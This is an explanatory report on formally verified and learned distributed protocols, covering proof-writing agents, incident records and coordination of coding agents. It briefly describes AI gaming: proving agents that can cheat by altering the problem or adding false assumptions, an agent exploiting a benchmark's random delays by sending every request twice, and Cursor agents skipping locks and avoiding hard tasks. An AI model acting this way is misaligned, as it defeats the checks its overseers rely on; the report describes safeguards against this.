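An earlier version, described in *Learning Distributed Protocols with Zero Knowledge* (Hui, Ripberger and colleagues, 2023), needed more hand-tuning. The researchers used trial and error to set the rewards at −2,000 for conflicting decisions, +100 for a correct result and −0.5 for no decision. After about an hour of training, it produced a correct three-server protocol for atomic commit, a task similar to consensus.

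### Two correct protocols can make a wrong one

Tree search alone often failed, because a task can have many correct protocols and training can combine parts of different ones. In the simplest case, protocol X uses the internal state a to mean "heading for 0", while protocol Y uses it to mean "heading for 1".

| Situation | Protocol X | Protocol Y | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1, everyone proposed 0 | Move to a | Move to b | Move to a, as in X |
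| Round 1, everyone proposed 1 | Move to b | Move to a | Move to a, as in Y |
| Round 2, everyone is in state a | Decide 0 | Decide 1 | No correct choice |

The search finds that moving to *a* and then deciding 0 wins when everyone proposes 0, and that moving to *a* and then deciding 1 wins when everyone proposes 1. Each strategy works in its own games, but when the two are combined in one table, the servers reach round 2 with no record of what they proposed. The robots in the narrow corridor had a similar problem when each learned half of a different solution.

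Mixed proposals leave even more freedom. If the servers propose 0, 0 and 1, either decision is valid, so separate games can push related entries in opposite directions. Some of the resulting mixtures are harmless because a later round without crashes gives all the survivors the same information again. Others are harmful, and more games of the same kind do little to separate them. Hui and colleagues found that longer training did not help plain tree search much.

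### Freezing entries and checking every run

GGMS looks for entries where two next states are almost equally likely, and *freezes* one of these entries by fixing its next state. In the example above, freezing "everyone proposed 0 → a" steers the search towards b when everyone proposed 1. If GGMS later reaches a game it cannot win with the frozen entries, it returns to the latest relevant choice and tries the alternative. There are finitely many tables, so this backtracking eventually finds a correct one if one exists, provided GGMS recognises dead ends accurately.

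GGMS speeds this up in two ways. It first freezes all the entries used in one simple game with only one valid outcome. This cannot rule out every solution, because any correct protocol can be made to match the frozen entries by renaming its internal states. GGMS then trains on games where messages are lost only in the last round, adds losses in earlier rounds, and leaves games with mixed proposals until the end.

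After each batch of 100 games, a checker simulates every run allowed at the current stage. With three servers, two rounds and at most one crash, the full check has 152 distinct runs, because each of the 8 possible combinations of proposals is tested with each of 19 failure patterns. In one pattern, no messages go missing. In the other 18 (3 × 2 × 3), one of three servers crashes in one of two rounds and fails to reach one peer, the other or both. Any run that fails becomes a counterexample, and 70% of later games replay them.

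GGMS stops only when the full check finds no failures, so the user knows when training has succeeded. A user of Palasamudram and colleagues' algorithm doesn't know this, because its last bad stage may not have happened yet.

### What GGMS found

Hui and colleagues ran each method ten times per setting, with a limit of two days for three servers and four days for four servers. The table gives the number of successful runs, and the average time includes only those runs.

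| Task | Servers | Crashes tolerated | Tree search alone | With freezing | Full GGMS | Average time for GGMS (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | 3 | 2 | 8 | 8 | 10 | 2 |
| Consensus | 4 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 9 | 12 |
| Consensus | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 56 |
| Atomic commit | 3 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 6 | 14 |
| Atomic commit | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 10 | 7 |
| Atomic commit | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 13 |

Some of the zeros may mean that the method was never run, because the researchers stopped testing the simpler methods on larger settings once they did badly. A success rate of six in ten also means something different here than it does for a deployed learned policy. Six runs of the method produced protocols that work in every execution the model allows, and the other four produced no protocol.

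For consensus, GGMS rediscovered rules similar to FloodSet. For atomic commit, it found a protocol that Hui and colleagues believe is new. Each server votes to commit or abort, and a single abort vote must make everyone abort. If all vote to commit and no message goes missing, they must commit. The version for one crash has two rounds:

1. If every vote arrives and all are "commit", move to a. Otherwise, move to b.
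2. If every state that arrives is a, commit. Otherwise, abort.

A missing message counts as an abort vote in round 1 but is ignored in round 2. In round 1, the server whose message is missing may have voted to abort, so committing without its vote would be unsafe. In round 2, suppose all three servers are in state a and one crashes after sending its message to only one of the other two. The server that got the message has received only a's and commits, so the other must ignore the missing message and commit too.

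GGMS handles only synchronous rounds and crashes. Every process must send the same message to all the others, and no process can decide before the last round. Computing time grows so quickly with the number of processes that Hui and colleagues expect to reach perhaps eight to ten for some protocols, but probably not 100. GGMS also searches for any correct protocol without trying to find a fast one.

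### From four servers to any number

A successful check with four servers does not prove that a protocol works with five. The usual way to prove safety for any number of servers is to find an *inductive invariant*, a condition that holds at the start, that every step preserves, and that implies the safety property. By induction, the condition then holds after any number of steps. If the argument for a single step works for any set of servers, so does the whole proof.

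The safety property often fails the second test. *Synthesizing Inductive Invariants for Distributed Protocols via IC3 and Large Language Models* (Cao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from two-phase commit, a protocol in which a coordinator collects votes and announces the result. A flag records that some server has voted no or failed, and the safety property requires the flag to be set whenever a server has aborted. If an abort message is waiting but the flag is not set, the state is safe because no server has aborted yet, but delivering the message would break the property. The protocol can never reach this state, and the proof has to establish that. Adding the condition "if an abort message exists, the flag is set" rules the state out.

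Claude Opus 4.6 proposed complete invariants for this protocol 44 times without success before it ran out of time. Each attempt combined 13 to 26 conditions, and the feedback did not identify the wrong ones. One wrong condition it often included was that the coordinator sends an abort message only if someone has not voted yes. A server can also vote yes and then crash, which leads to an abort message too.

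Cao and colleagues' tool, IC3Syn, breaks the problem into smaller ones. A conventional search program finds one dangerous state at a time and prompts the language model for a general condition that excludes it. Model checkers test each condition on a small instance and reject bad ones. On two-phase commit, this took two calls to the model and less than three minutes. IC3Syn found invariants for all 29 protocols tested, including a Raft-based one from the database MongoDB that none of four earlier tools had solved. For each protocol, the researchers then used a proof system to confirm that the invariant holds for any number of processes.

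### Proofs written by language models

By autumn 2026, language models could write this kind of proof in large numbers. In *TLA-Verus*, Strelbytska, Mészáros and colleagues (2026) started from descriptions of systems in TLA+, a language that Amazon and MongoDB engineers use to model distributed systems. They used a conventional program to translate these descriptions into 5,160 usable problems for the Verus proof checker. Language-model agents proved 3,094 of them. In a comparison of 492 problems, the median cost was $1.67 per proof.

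In a separate test of 40 problems, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol Pro each proved all 40. Liveness was the hardest kind of property for the weaker models. Across all eleven models, 58 of 110 liveness attempts succeeded, compared with 73 to 76 for each of the three kinds of safety property. A liveness proof also needs a *fairness* assumption, such as that a server which can always take a step eventually takes it, because otherwise an execution in which nothing ever happens would be legal.

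Verus checks every proof, so the agents do not have to be trusted to write correct proofs. They can still cheat by changing the problem or by adding a false assumption, from which any theorem follows. Strelbytska and colleagues therefore check for both separately, under an account that the proving agent cannot control. The system still cannot reliably tell a false property from a true one that is hard to prove.

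The same approach works for hardware. In *Formal Verification of an Out-of-Order Multiprocessor against an In-Order Weak-Memory ISA* (2026), agents wrote most of a machine-checked proof that covers any number of processor cores. People had to approve changes to the design and the specification, but the agents could freely change intermediate steps, because those don't affect what the final theorem states.

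### A consensus protocol designed by agents

GGMS searches a small space without examples. In *The End of Consensus Research?*, Burgelin, Guerraoui and colleagues (2026) instead gave a coding agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol notes on 22 consensus papers, a framework for writing and testing protocols, and a definition of safety written in the proof-checking language Lean. The agent designed, programmed and tested candidates for 20 rounds, then wrote a safety proof for the best one, A-greement. The whole process took about 24 hours and would have cost roughly $200 at list prices.

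A-greement stores data on several servers and lets a nearby one answer most reads. When 5% of requests were writes, its average response time was 33% lower than that of the fastest existing protocol tested. When half were writes, it was 12% lower, but the slowest 1% of requests took longer than under the best alternative. These figures are averages over emulated networks with five or nine servers. Before deployment, a planner assigns roles to the servers based on the expected traffic. If the forecast is wrong, A-greement may be slow, but it remains safe.

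The model and proof of A-greement take up about 98,000 lines of Lean. The proof establishes *linearizability*, which means that clients get the same answers as they would from a single server handling one request at a time, in an order that respects real time. It does not establish liveness. In crash tests with five servers, throughput recovered within about three seconds of each failure, but there were only nine runs.

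The researchers also had to remove two problems from the agent's work before the final evaluation. Their benchmark gave each message an independent random delay, so the agent sent every request twice over separate connections and used whichever copy arrived first. This would gain little on a real network, where messages sent together to the same destination usually have similar delays. A-greement had also inherited a flaw from Bodega, a published protocol it borrowed from.

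While writing reference proofs for existing protocols, the agent found four previously unreported flaws in two of them. One involves an optional shortcut in Bodega that lets a server return a new value as soon as it knows a majority has accepted it, even if the leader is still waiting for the same confirmations. A client could read 7 from that server, then ask the leader and be told that no value exists.

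*KCensus* (2026) takes a more conventional approach, treating the design of a consensus protocol's fast path as an optimisation problem with conditions for safe recovery. It cut average latency by up to 16%, but the method itself has not yet been machine-checked.

### Changing a protocol without causing deadlock

Engineers more often modify a protocol than design a new one, and a small change by one participant can leave another waiting forever. *Specification-Guided Synthesis of Deadlock-Free Communication Protocol Refinements with Large Language Models* (Li, Hou and Yoshida, 2026) presents Syntropy, which uses a language model to propose changes and a checker to reject unsafe ones.

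Their example is an aggregator that receives updates from client p and then client q, and sends a combined result to a model store. An aggregator that accepts q's update first is a safe replacement, because the two updates are independent. An aggregator that stops accepting q's updates can cause a deadlock if the other participants behave as before. A safe replacement is called a *refinement*, and it may accept more kinds of message, send fewer kinds, or reorder certain independent messages.

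No program can decide in every case whether one protocol refines another. Syntropy therefore uses a checker that accepts only valid refinements but may reject some valid ones. While the model is writing, a quick filter discards partial proposals that cannot lead to a valid refinement. The checker then examines each finished proposal.

Of the grammatically correct proposals from a fine-tuned model with 7 billion parameters, 60.4% passed the evaluation's checker without this monitoring and 99.2% passed with it. Monitoring roughly tripled the number of tokens used. Larger general-purpose models were accurate but often produced nothing usable. GPT-5.5 generated refinements for 18% of the test protocols and DeepSeek-V4-Pro for 4%, while the fine-tuned models generated them for all of the protocols.

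The guarantee covers only communication. For example, an aggregator that could send either a standard or a weighted result may safely switch to always sending the standard one. This cannot cause a deadlock, but it could make the trained model worse.

### The wrong specification

A checker can confirm only the properties that people give it. GGMS's specification for atomic commit requires the servers to commit if all vote to commit and no message goes missing. Without this requirement, a table that always aborts would pass every check.

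Omissions from a specification can be much harder to notice. In Bodega's implementation, a client that times out sends its write again under a new identifier. Suppose the first attempt sets x to 1 but the reply is late. Another client reads 1 and sets x to 2, and then the first client's retry sets x back to 1. The servers agree on the order of all three writes, so a proof that treats each request as a separate write would still hold. The error is detectable only if the specification defines both attempts as the same write.

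Specifications taken from existing material can also be too narrow. *Pre-QED* (2026) discusses a system that derives specifications from test programs, so each proof covers only the sequence of calls in one test. Translating prose descriptions into formulas is no safer. Dantas and colleagues found that the resulting formulas usually have correct syntax but often have the wrong meaning.

A security proof can succeed just because the modeled protocol never runs. In *MASTA* (Xiao, Deng and colleagues, 2026), agents turn written descriptions of security protocols into formal models. If a mistake prevents the protocol from running, no secret is ever created, so it is trivially true that the attacker never learns one. MASTA therefore checks after adding each rule that an honest run is still possible. This check catches models that cannot run, but it can miss a model that runs and describes the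 wrong protocol.

### The wrong failure model

GGMS's atomic commit protocol is correct if messages go missing only when their sender crashes. Suppose instead that three healthy servers all vote to commit on a network that sometimes delivers messages too late:

- In round 1, P1's vote reaches P2 late. P2 moves to b, and the other two move to a.
- In round 2, P2's message reaches P3 late. P3 has received only a's, so it commits.
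- P1 and P2 have both received a b, so they abort.

The exhaustive check never tried this run because it would have treated the first missing message as a crash of P1 and the second as a crash of P2, and the protocol tolerates only one crash. A-greement allows for late messages but assumes that a crashed server never restarts. Its surviving servers keep accepted commands in memory, so a server that restarted with empty memory and rejoined under its old identity could have lost its record of a write it had voted for.

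### Code that departs from the model

Engineers can copy GGMS's table into a program, but they still have to write the code that sends messages, ends each round and decides when a message is missing. An error in that code can break the protocol even if every table entry is correct. A-greement's proof is about a Lean model, but its servers run about 8,300 lines of Go. Burgelin and colleagues rely on a human expert to check that the code matches the model.

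Such mismatches can introduce errors into working code. Burgelin and colleagues report that the agents in *Agora* (2026) found 15 new logic defects in code for Raft and three other consensus protocols. TLA+ has no built-in way to detect when a program no longer matches its specification. Strelbytska and colleagues chose Verus partly because the program, its specification and the proof that they match can all be written in one language, but they have not yet connected their proofs to working implementations.

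In *Inductive Deductive Synthesis* (2026), agents write a program and its proof together, so the proof covers the code itself. The agents have produced verified distributed data stores this way from specifications written by people. According to Burgelin and colleagues, these systems do not involve fault-tolerant agreement or crash recovery, so nobody has yet used the method on a protocol like A-greement.

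## Records of proven and learned systems in service

Audits and incident reports can show which of a proof's assumptions fail in practice and which parts of a working system the proof never covered. Most of these records concern hand-designed protocols. Operators have published much less about learned coordination, and most of that is about its performance.

### Bugs around verified code

For *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three research systems with machine-checked proofs. IronFleet implements a version of Paxos, Verdi implements Raft, and Chapar is a data store that guarantees *causal consistency*, meaning a client who can see an effect can also see its cause. The researchers found 16 bugs, none in the verified protocols.

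| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shim layer, the unverified code between the verified code and the network or disk | 11 | Verdi erased its old snapshot before safely saving the new one, so a crash in between lost data |
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification allowed a server to carry out the same request twice |
| Verification tools | 3 | IronFleet's build tool reported success for any program if the prover crashed |

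One of Chapar's bugs arose because its algorithm assumes a reliable network, but Chapar sent its updates over UDP, which can lose or duplicate packets. Suppose a client sets a key to "NA" and then to "Request", and a second client reads "Request" and writes "Reply" to another key. If the network then delivers the "NA" update again, Chapar reapplies it, and a third client can read "Reply" while the first key is back to "NA".

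The researchers demonstrated the gap in IronFleet's specification by changing seven lines of code to switch off the removal of duplicate requests. The program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the gap and did not consider removing duplicates part of linearizability.

Nine of the 11 shim-layer bugs made servers crash or hang. Verdi and Chapar aimed to prove only safety, so their proofs would not have ruled out these failures even if they had covered the shim layer. One crash occurred in code that a tool had generated from verified code. When a server came back after missing more than 500,000 requests, the leader listed the missing entries with a recursive function and ran out of stack memory. The function was logically correct, but the proof did not account for memory. IronFleet had the fewest unverified components, and the researchers found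 no bugs in its shim layer.

Fonseca and colleagues also sampled a year of bug reports for four unverified systems: LogCabin, ZooKeeper, etcd and Cassandra. Of 555 bugs, 12 (2%) were in the protocols, with at least one in each system, while storage and management tools accounted for 70%. Verification therefore seems to prevent a rare kind of bug that persists even in mature software. They warn against comparing the totals for verified and unverified systems, because the unverified ones have far more features and users, and the researchers searched the two groups for bugs differently.

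The code next to a consensus protocol can rely on false assumptions too. Peter Mattis, a co-founder of Cockroach Labs, described an example to Sridharan, MacCárthaigh and colleagues in *Panel*. The company's database uses Raft to replicate data, but its servers exchange their names through a simpler gossip protocol. The gossip code assumed that no server would reuse another's name. After a restart, Kubernetes, which starts and stops programs across many machines, often made two servers briefly appear to share a name, and the database then deleted information it needed.

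### A shortcut in Raft code

In 2026, Lim and colleagues at Antithesis, a company that sells software testing, reported bugs in every Raft implementation they had tested. Their test ran three servers under simulated network faults and compared hashes of all the commands each server had applied. In one run, the servers matched for 243 commands, then one applied a different 244th command.

Their detailed example is HashiCorp Raft, which several widely used infrastructure tools depend on. Raft's proof treats the handling of each message as a single, uninterrupted step. HashiCorp Raft normally follows this rule, but it handles *heartbeats*, the messages that show a leader is still active, on a separate thread. This can cause the following sequence:

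1. Server A believes it leads term 7. B has already won term 8, but A doesn't know this yet.
2. A receives a client's command and prepares to add it to its log.
3. B's heartbeat arrives on the other thread and raises A's term number to 8.
4. A labels the command as an entry from term 8, although B leads that term.

Two different commands can now have the same position and term number, which the protocol relies on never happening. The servers can then commit different commands.

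The testers also found a deadlock and a livelock. The livelock arose because the code omitted the Raft paper's rule that a server must, in certain cases, discard its old log after receiving a snapshot. The server kept the old entries, rejected the leader's next update because of them, received another snapshot, and repeated the cycle. These tests used far more network faults than most systems experience, so they do not measure how often the bugs occur in service.

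### Chord's claimed proof

A proof can also be wrong. Chord is a 2001 protocol for storing data across many computers that may join, leave or crash at any time. Its original papers claimed "provable correctness", and a companion paper listed seven invariants. Zave (2016) reports in *Reasoning about Identifier Spaces* that none of the seven is an invariant and that the original protocol can leave some computers permanently unreachable. The model checker Alloy revealed the errors.

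Chord arranges computers in a ring by number, and each one stores a pointer to the next, called its successor. If computer 10 joins between 7 and 19, it makes 19 its successor and notifies 19, which records 10 as its predecessor. When 7 next checks with 19, it receives 10's number and makes 10 its own successor. Each computer also keeps a list of later successors in case the first one crashes.

Chord is supposed to repair all its pointers eventually if the changes stop. This requires that there never be more than one ring, because Chord cannot join two separate rings. The original protocol could violate this property, among others.

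Zave gives a corrected version that is as efficient as the original, with an informal proof for networks of any size and an automated check for small ones. *It Takes a Village* (2025) notes that the new proof's invariant does not resemble the seven original ones. The corrected version still assumes that messages between live computers are reliable, that time-outs detect crashes perfectly, and that no computer ever loses every successor on its list.

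Critics replied that the flaws were obvious to anyone implementing Chord or too unlikely to matter. Zave answered that some implementations kept them, and that users had reported unreliable behaviour that was hard to diagnose. Nobody seems to have measured how often the flaws caused failures. Developers at Amazon credit the discovery of these flaws with convincing them that formal methods could be useful for real distributed systems.

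### The DynamoDB outage of October 2025

DynamoDB is a database service from Amazon Web Services (AWS) that many other services depend on. Its engineers had checked a formal model of its Paxos-based replication protocol. In October 2025, a different component made DynamoDB unreachable in one region for almost three hours.

Customers connect to DynamoDB through a name that the Domain Name System (DNS) translates into network addresses. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes how a program called the Planner regularly produces a new plan for these addresses, and three independent Enactors put the plans into effect. The failure involved two of the Enactors:

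1. The first Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the current one, then fell behind while retrying its updates.
2. The Planner produced many newer plans, and the second Enactor applied one of them.
3. The first Enactor, relying on its earlier check, replaced the new plan with its own outdated one.
4. The second Enactor's clean-up program deleted the outdated plan, which was now in use.

The region's DNS record was then empty. Engineers had to repair it by hand, because the missing plan also prevented every Enactor from installing another. The DynamoDB engineer Craig Howard explains why in a talk that Kazuya transcribes in *AWS re:Invent 2025*. Each update saved a pointer to the previous plan so that operators could go back to it, and the program could not handle a previous plan that no longer existed.

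*TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition* (2025) reproduces the error in a small model. The model checker finds a run in which an Enactor deletes the active plan if receiving a plan, applying it and cleaning up are three separate steps. This never happens if they are one indivisible step. Ordinary testing may never produce the necessary timing, and Howard said a test could run a million times without it.

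AWS had no formal model of this DNS system before the outage. When Howard's team built one afterwards, they found that the original design was correct but the code had gradually departed from it in small details. Howard therefore thought that a model from the start would not necessarily have helped. The team then used an AI assistant, Amazon Q, to compare the model with the production code. Amazon Q found the differences that had caused the failure, along with some harmless simplifications in the model.

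The outage also caused a livelock in another hand-designed system. AWS's virtual server service, EC2, needs a current lease on each physical machine before it can start new virtual servers there. Many leases expired while DynamoDB was unavailable. When DynamoDB returned, so many leases needed renewal that attempts timed out before they finished, and each timeout queued another attempt. Engineers had to limit incoming work and restart some of the management servers.

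AWS reports no fault in DynamoDB's replication protocol. The failures occurred in the coordination code around it, for which AWS mentions no proof of safety or liveness.

### A half-broken switch at Cloudflare

In a 2020 outage at the internet company Cloudflare, the consensus protocol itself stopped making progress. *A Byzantine failure in the real world*, by Lianza and Snook, describes three servers running etcd, a data store that uses Raft. A partial switch failure cut the connection between node 1 and the leader, node 3, but both could still communicate with node 2.

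Node 1 treated the leader as failed and kept starting elections and voting for itself. Node 2 voted for node 3. Each election blocked writes, so the data store became read-only even though nodes 2 and 3 formed a majority and could reach each other. Raft's basic rules do not guarantee a stable leader in this situation. Two additions fix the problem: a server holds a trial vote before it starts a real election, and a leader steps down if it loses contact with a majority.

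The switch recovered after six minutes, but the incident lasted over six and a half hours. While etcd was read-only, the database management system promoted a new primary database without losing data, but a defect then forced the system to rebuild every copy. One database received too many requests to work properly without those copies.

Lianza and Snook first called the switch failure Byzantine, but later accepted that *omission fault* was a better term, because messages went missing but no server sent false ones. The distinction affects the remedy, since a protocol can tolerate omission faults without the extra servers that Byzantine agreement requires.

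### Aircraft collision avoidance

Large passenger aircraft carry a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. In the established system, TCAS II, engineers hand-wrote the rules for choosing this advice. Two aircraft coordinate by radio so that they move in opposite directions. If both choose the same direction, the one with the higher identification number reverses its choice.

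The scheme also depends on pilots following its instructions. In 2002, over Überlingen in Germany, TCAS gave two crews compatible instructions, telling one to climb and the other to descend. The first crew instead followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend, and the aircraft collided, killing 71 people.

ACAS X, developed for the US Federal Aviation Administration, replaces the hand-written rules for choosing advice with computed tables. Engineers first write a model of an encounter, with probabilities for how the aircraft may move. They assign a high cost to a near-collision and smaller costs to alerts and changes of advice. A program then calculates the expected total cost Q of giving advice a in state s:

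Q(s, a) = C(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) min Q(s′, a′)

C is the immediate cost and P is the probability of reaching the next state s′. The sum covers all possible next states, and the minimum covers all the advice a′ available in s′. During flight, ACAS X estimates the current state and uses the table to find the advice with the lowest cost.

The tables in ACAS X come from optimisation over a model that people wrote, not from a neural network trained on flights. The calculation minimises an average, so it does not prove that the aircraft will never collide. But the tables are finite and fixed before certification, which makes them easier to examine than a large network. ACAS X also keeps fixed rules for coordinating with other aircraft. The standards body RTCA published a standard for the system in 2018.

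Jean-Baptiste Jeannin, André Platzer and colleagues analysed a development version of ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, in 2015. They used a theorem prover to establish when each piece of advice is safe, assuming that the pilot responds with at least a certain acceleration and the other aircraft keeps to a specified kind of path. They then checked the tables that ACAS X uses to choose its advice and found states where the advice did not meet these conditions. Some of these cases may be harmless, because the system can change its advice a moment later, but the comparison gave the developers specific situations to investigate.

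The tables in a version for drones take up gigabytes, so researchers have trained small neural networks to approximate them. The networks' output can differ from the tables. Researchers used the solver that Katz and colleagues introduced in 2017 to prove some expected properties of these networks and find inputs that violated others.

### Warehouse robots and data-centre networks

In 2025, Amazon announced that it had deployed its millionth warehouse robot and introduced DeepFleet, a set of learned models that it said would coordinate the robots and cut their travel time by 10%. AWS has since said that DeepFleet already coordinates thousands of robots and reduces travel time by the same 10%.

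The technical paper, *DeepFleet* (2025), describes a more limited task. Amazon's researchers trained four kinds of model to predict how robots would move, and hoped eventually to use them beyond simulation, such as for adaptive routing. They tested the models on a week of data from seven warehouse floors not in the training set. The best model's predicted paths over the next 60 seconds differed from the real ones by an average of 8.7 metres, even after adjusting for differences in timing, but its error in predicting the share of time lost to congestion was only 3.4%.

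Forecasts like these could help a planner avoid traffic jams, but they are far too imprecise to keep two robots out of the same cell, so some other mechanism must prevent collisions. The paper describes a fixed map of permitted moves and a central coordinator that assigns tasks, so the learned models do not control the whole system. The 10% figure measures travel time, and an operator would need separate figures for collisions and deadlocks.

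Data-centre networks provide a clearer example of a learned component with a fixed protocol underneath. In 2021, Siyu Yan and colleagues described ACC, in which each network switch learns when to warn senders about congestion. A switch normally marks packets when its queue exceeds a threshold, and the senders slow down in response. ACC adjusts only the threshold, so the senders keep their existing rules. The researchers reported that ACC was in use in data-centre networks and that, in a production environment with 300 machines, it allowed up to 20% more storage operations per second than carefully tuned fixed thresholds. These gains do not measure how often ACC chooses a poor threshold or whether some flows starve.

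### Coding agents and their locks

Companies that run large teams of coding agents have described their coordination failures more openly. In January 2026, Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, published an account of trying to run many agents on one project. At first, the agents had equal status and claimed tasks in a shared file protected by a lock. Some held the lock too long or never released it, and some changed the file without taking the lock. Even when the lock worked, twenty agents progressed only as fast as two or three.

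Cursor's agents were themselves responsible for following the locking rule, but a lock guarantees exclusive access only if software prevents agents from writing without it. Cursor next tried optimistic concurrency control, which rejects an update if the data has changed since the agent read it. This was more reliable, but the agents began to avoid difficult tasks and make small, safe changes. Cursor finally had some agents plan and others carry out assigned tasks. With this arrangement, the agents wrote more than a million lines of code for a web browser in about a week.

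In February 2026, Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic described a project in which 16 copies of Claude wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions. To claim a task, an agent added a text file to a shared code repository managed by Git, a standard version-control program. If two agents claimed the same task, Git accepted the first claim and the second agent had to choose another task. The agents' changes often conflicted, but the agents usually resolved the conflicts.

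The locks stopped helping when the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel. This was one large task, so all 16 agents encountered the same bug, fixed it separately and overwrote each other's work. Carlini solved this by compiling most of the kernel's files with an established compiler and a random selection of the rest with the new one. Different agents then found bugs in different files. The finished compiler had about 100,000 lines, could build a working Linux kernel and cost nearly $20,000 to produce.

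In both projects, ordinary software still decided which updates to accept. Carlini also used automatic tests to stop new changes from breaking existing features. Both accounts are consistent with the controlled experiments in which agents duplicated or overwrote each other's work, but each comes from a company that sells coding agents and describes a project the company chose to publicise.

### Why the failure rates cannot be compared

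Companies decide which failures to publish. AWS promises a public summary when an incident has broad and significant effects on customers, so smaller failures and near misses may never appear. A company that removes a learned controller after poor results has even less reason to write about it. The number of published incidents is therefore a poor measure of how often either kind of system fails.

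The available records also measure different things. Fonseca and colleagues counted bugs, Lim and colleagues looked for violations under deliberately severe network faults, AWS and Cloudflare reported hours of disruption, and Amazon reported an improvement in average travel time for DeepFleet. These figures do not allow a meaningful comparison of safety.

No published study appears to compare the failure rates of a proven protocol and a learned replacement doing the same job in service. Such a study would need similar workloads, the same definition of failure and a count of operating hours for both systems. It would also have to include failures in the surrounding software, since a customer cannot use a database whose DNS record is empty, however reliable its consensus protocol is.

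Large operators may already have enough data to estimate a learned controller's collision rate. Amazon trained one DeepFleet model on about 5 million robot-hours of movement. If a learned controller ran for that long without a collision, the rule of three would put its collision rate below 0.6 per million robot-hours with 95% confidence, provided the hours were independent and conditions stayed the same. To compare that with the existing controller, Amazon would also have to publish the number of collisions under that controller on comparable floors.
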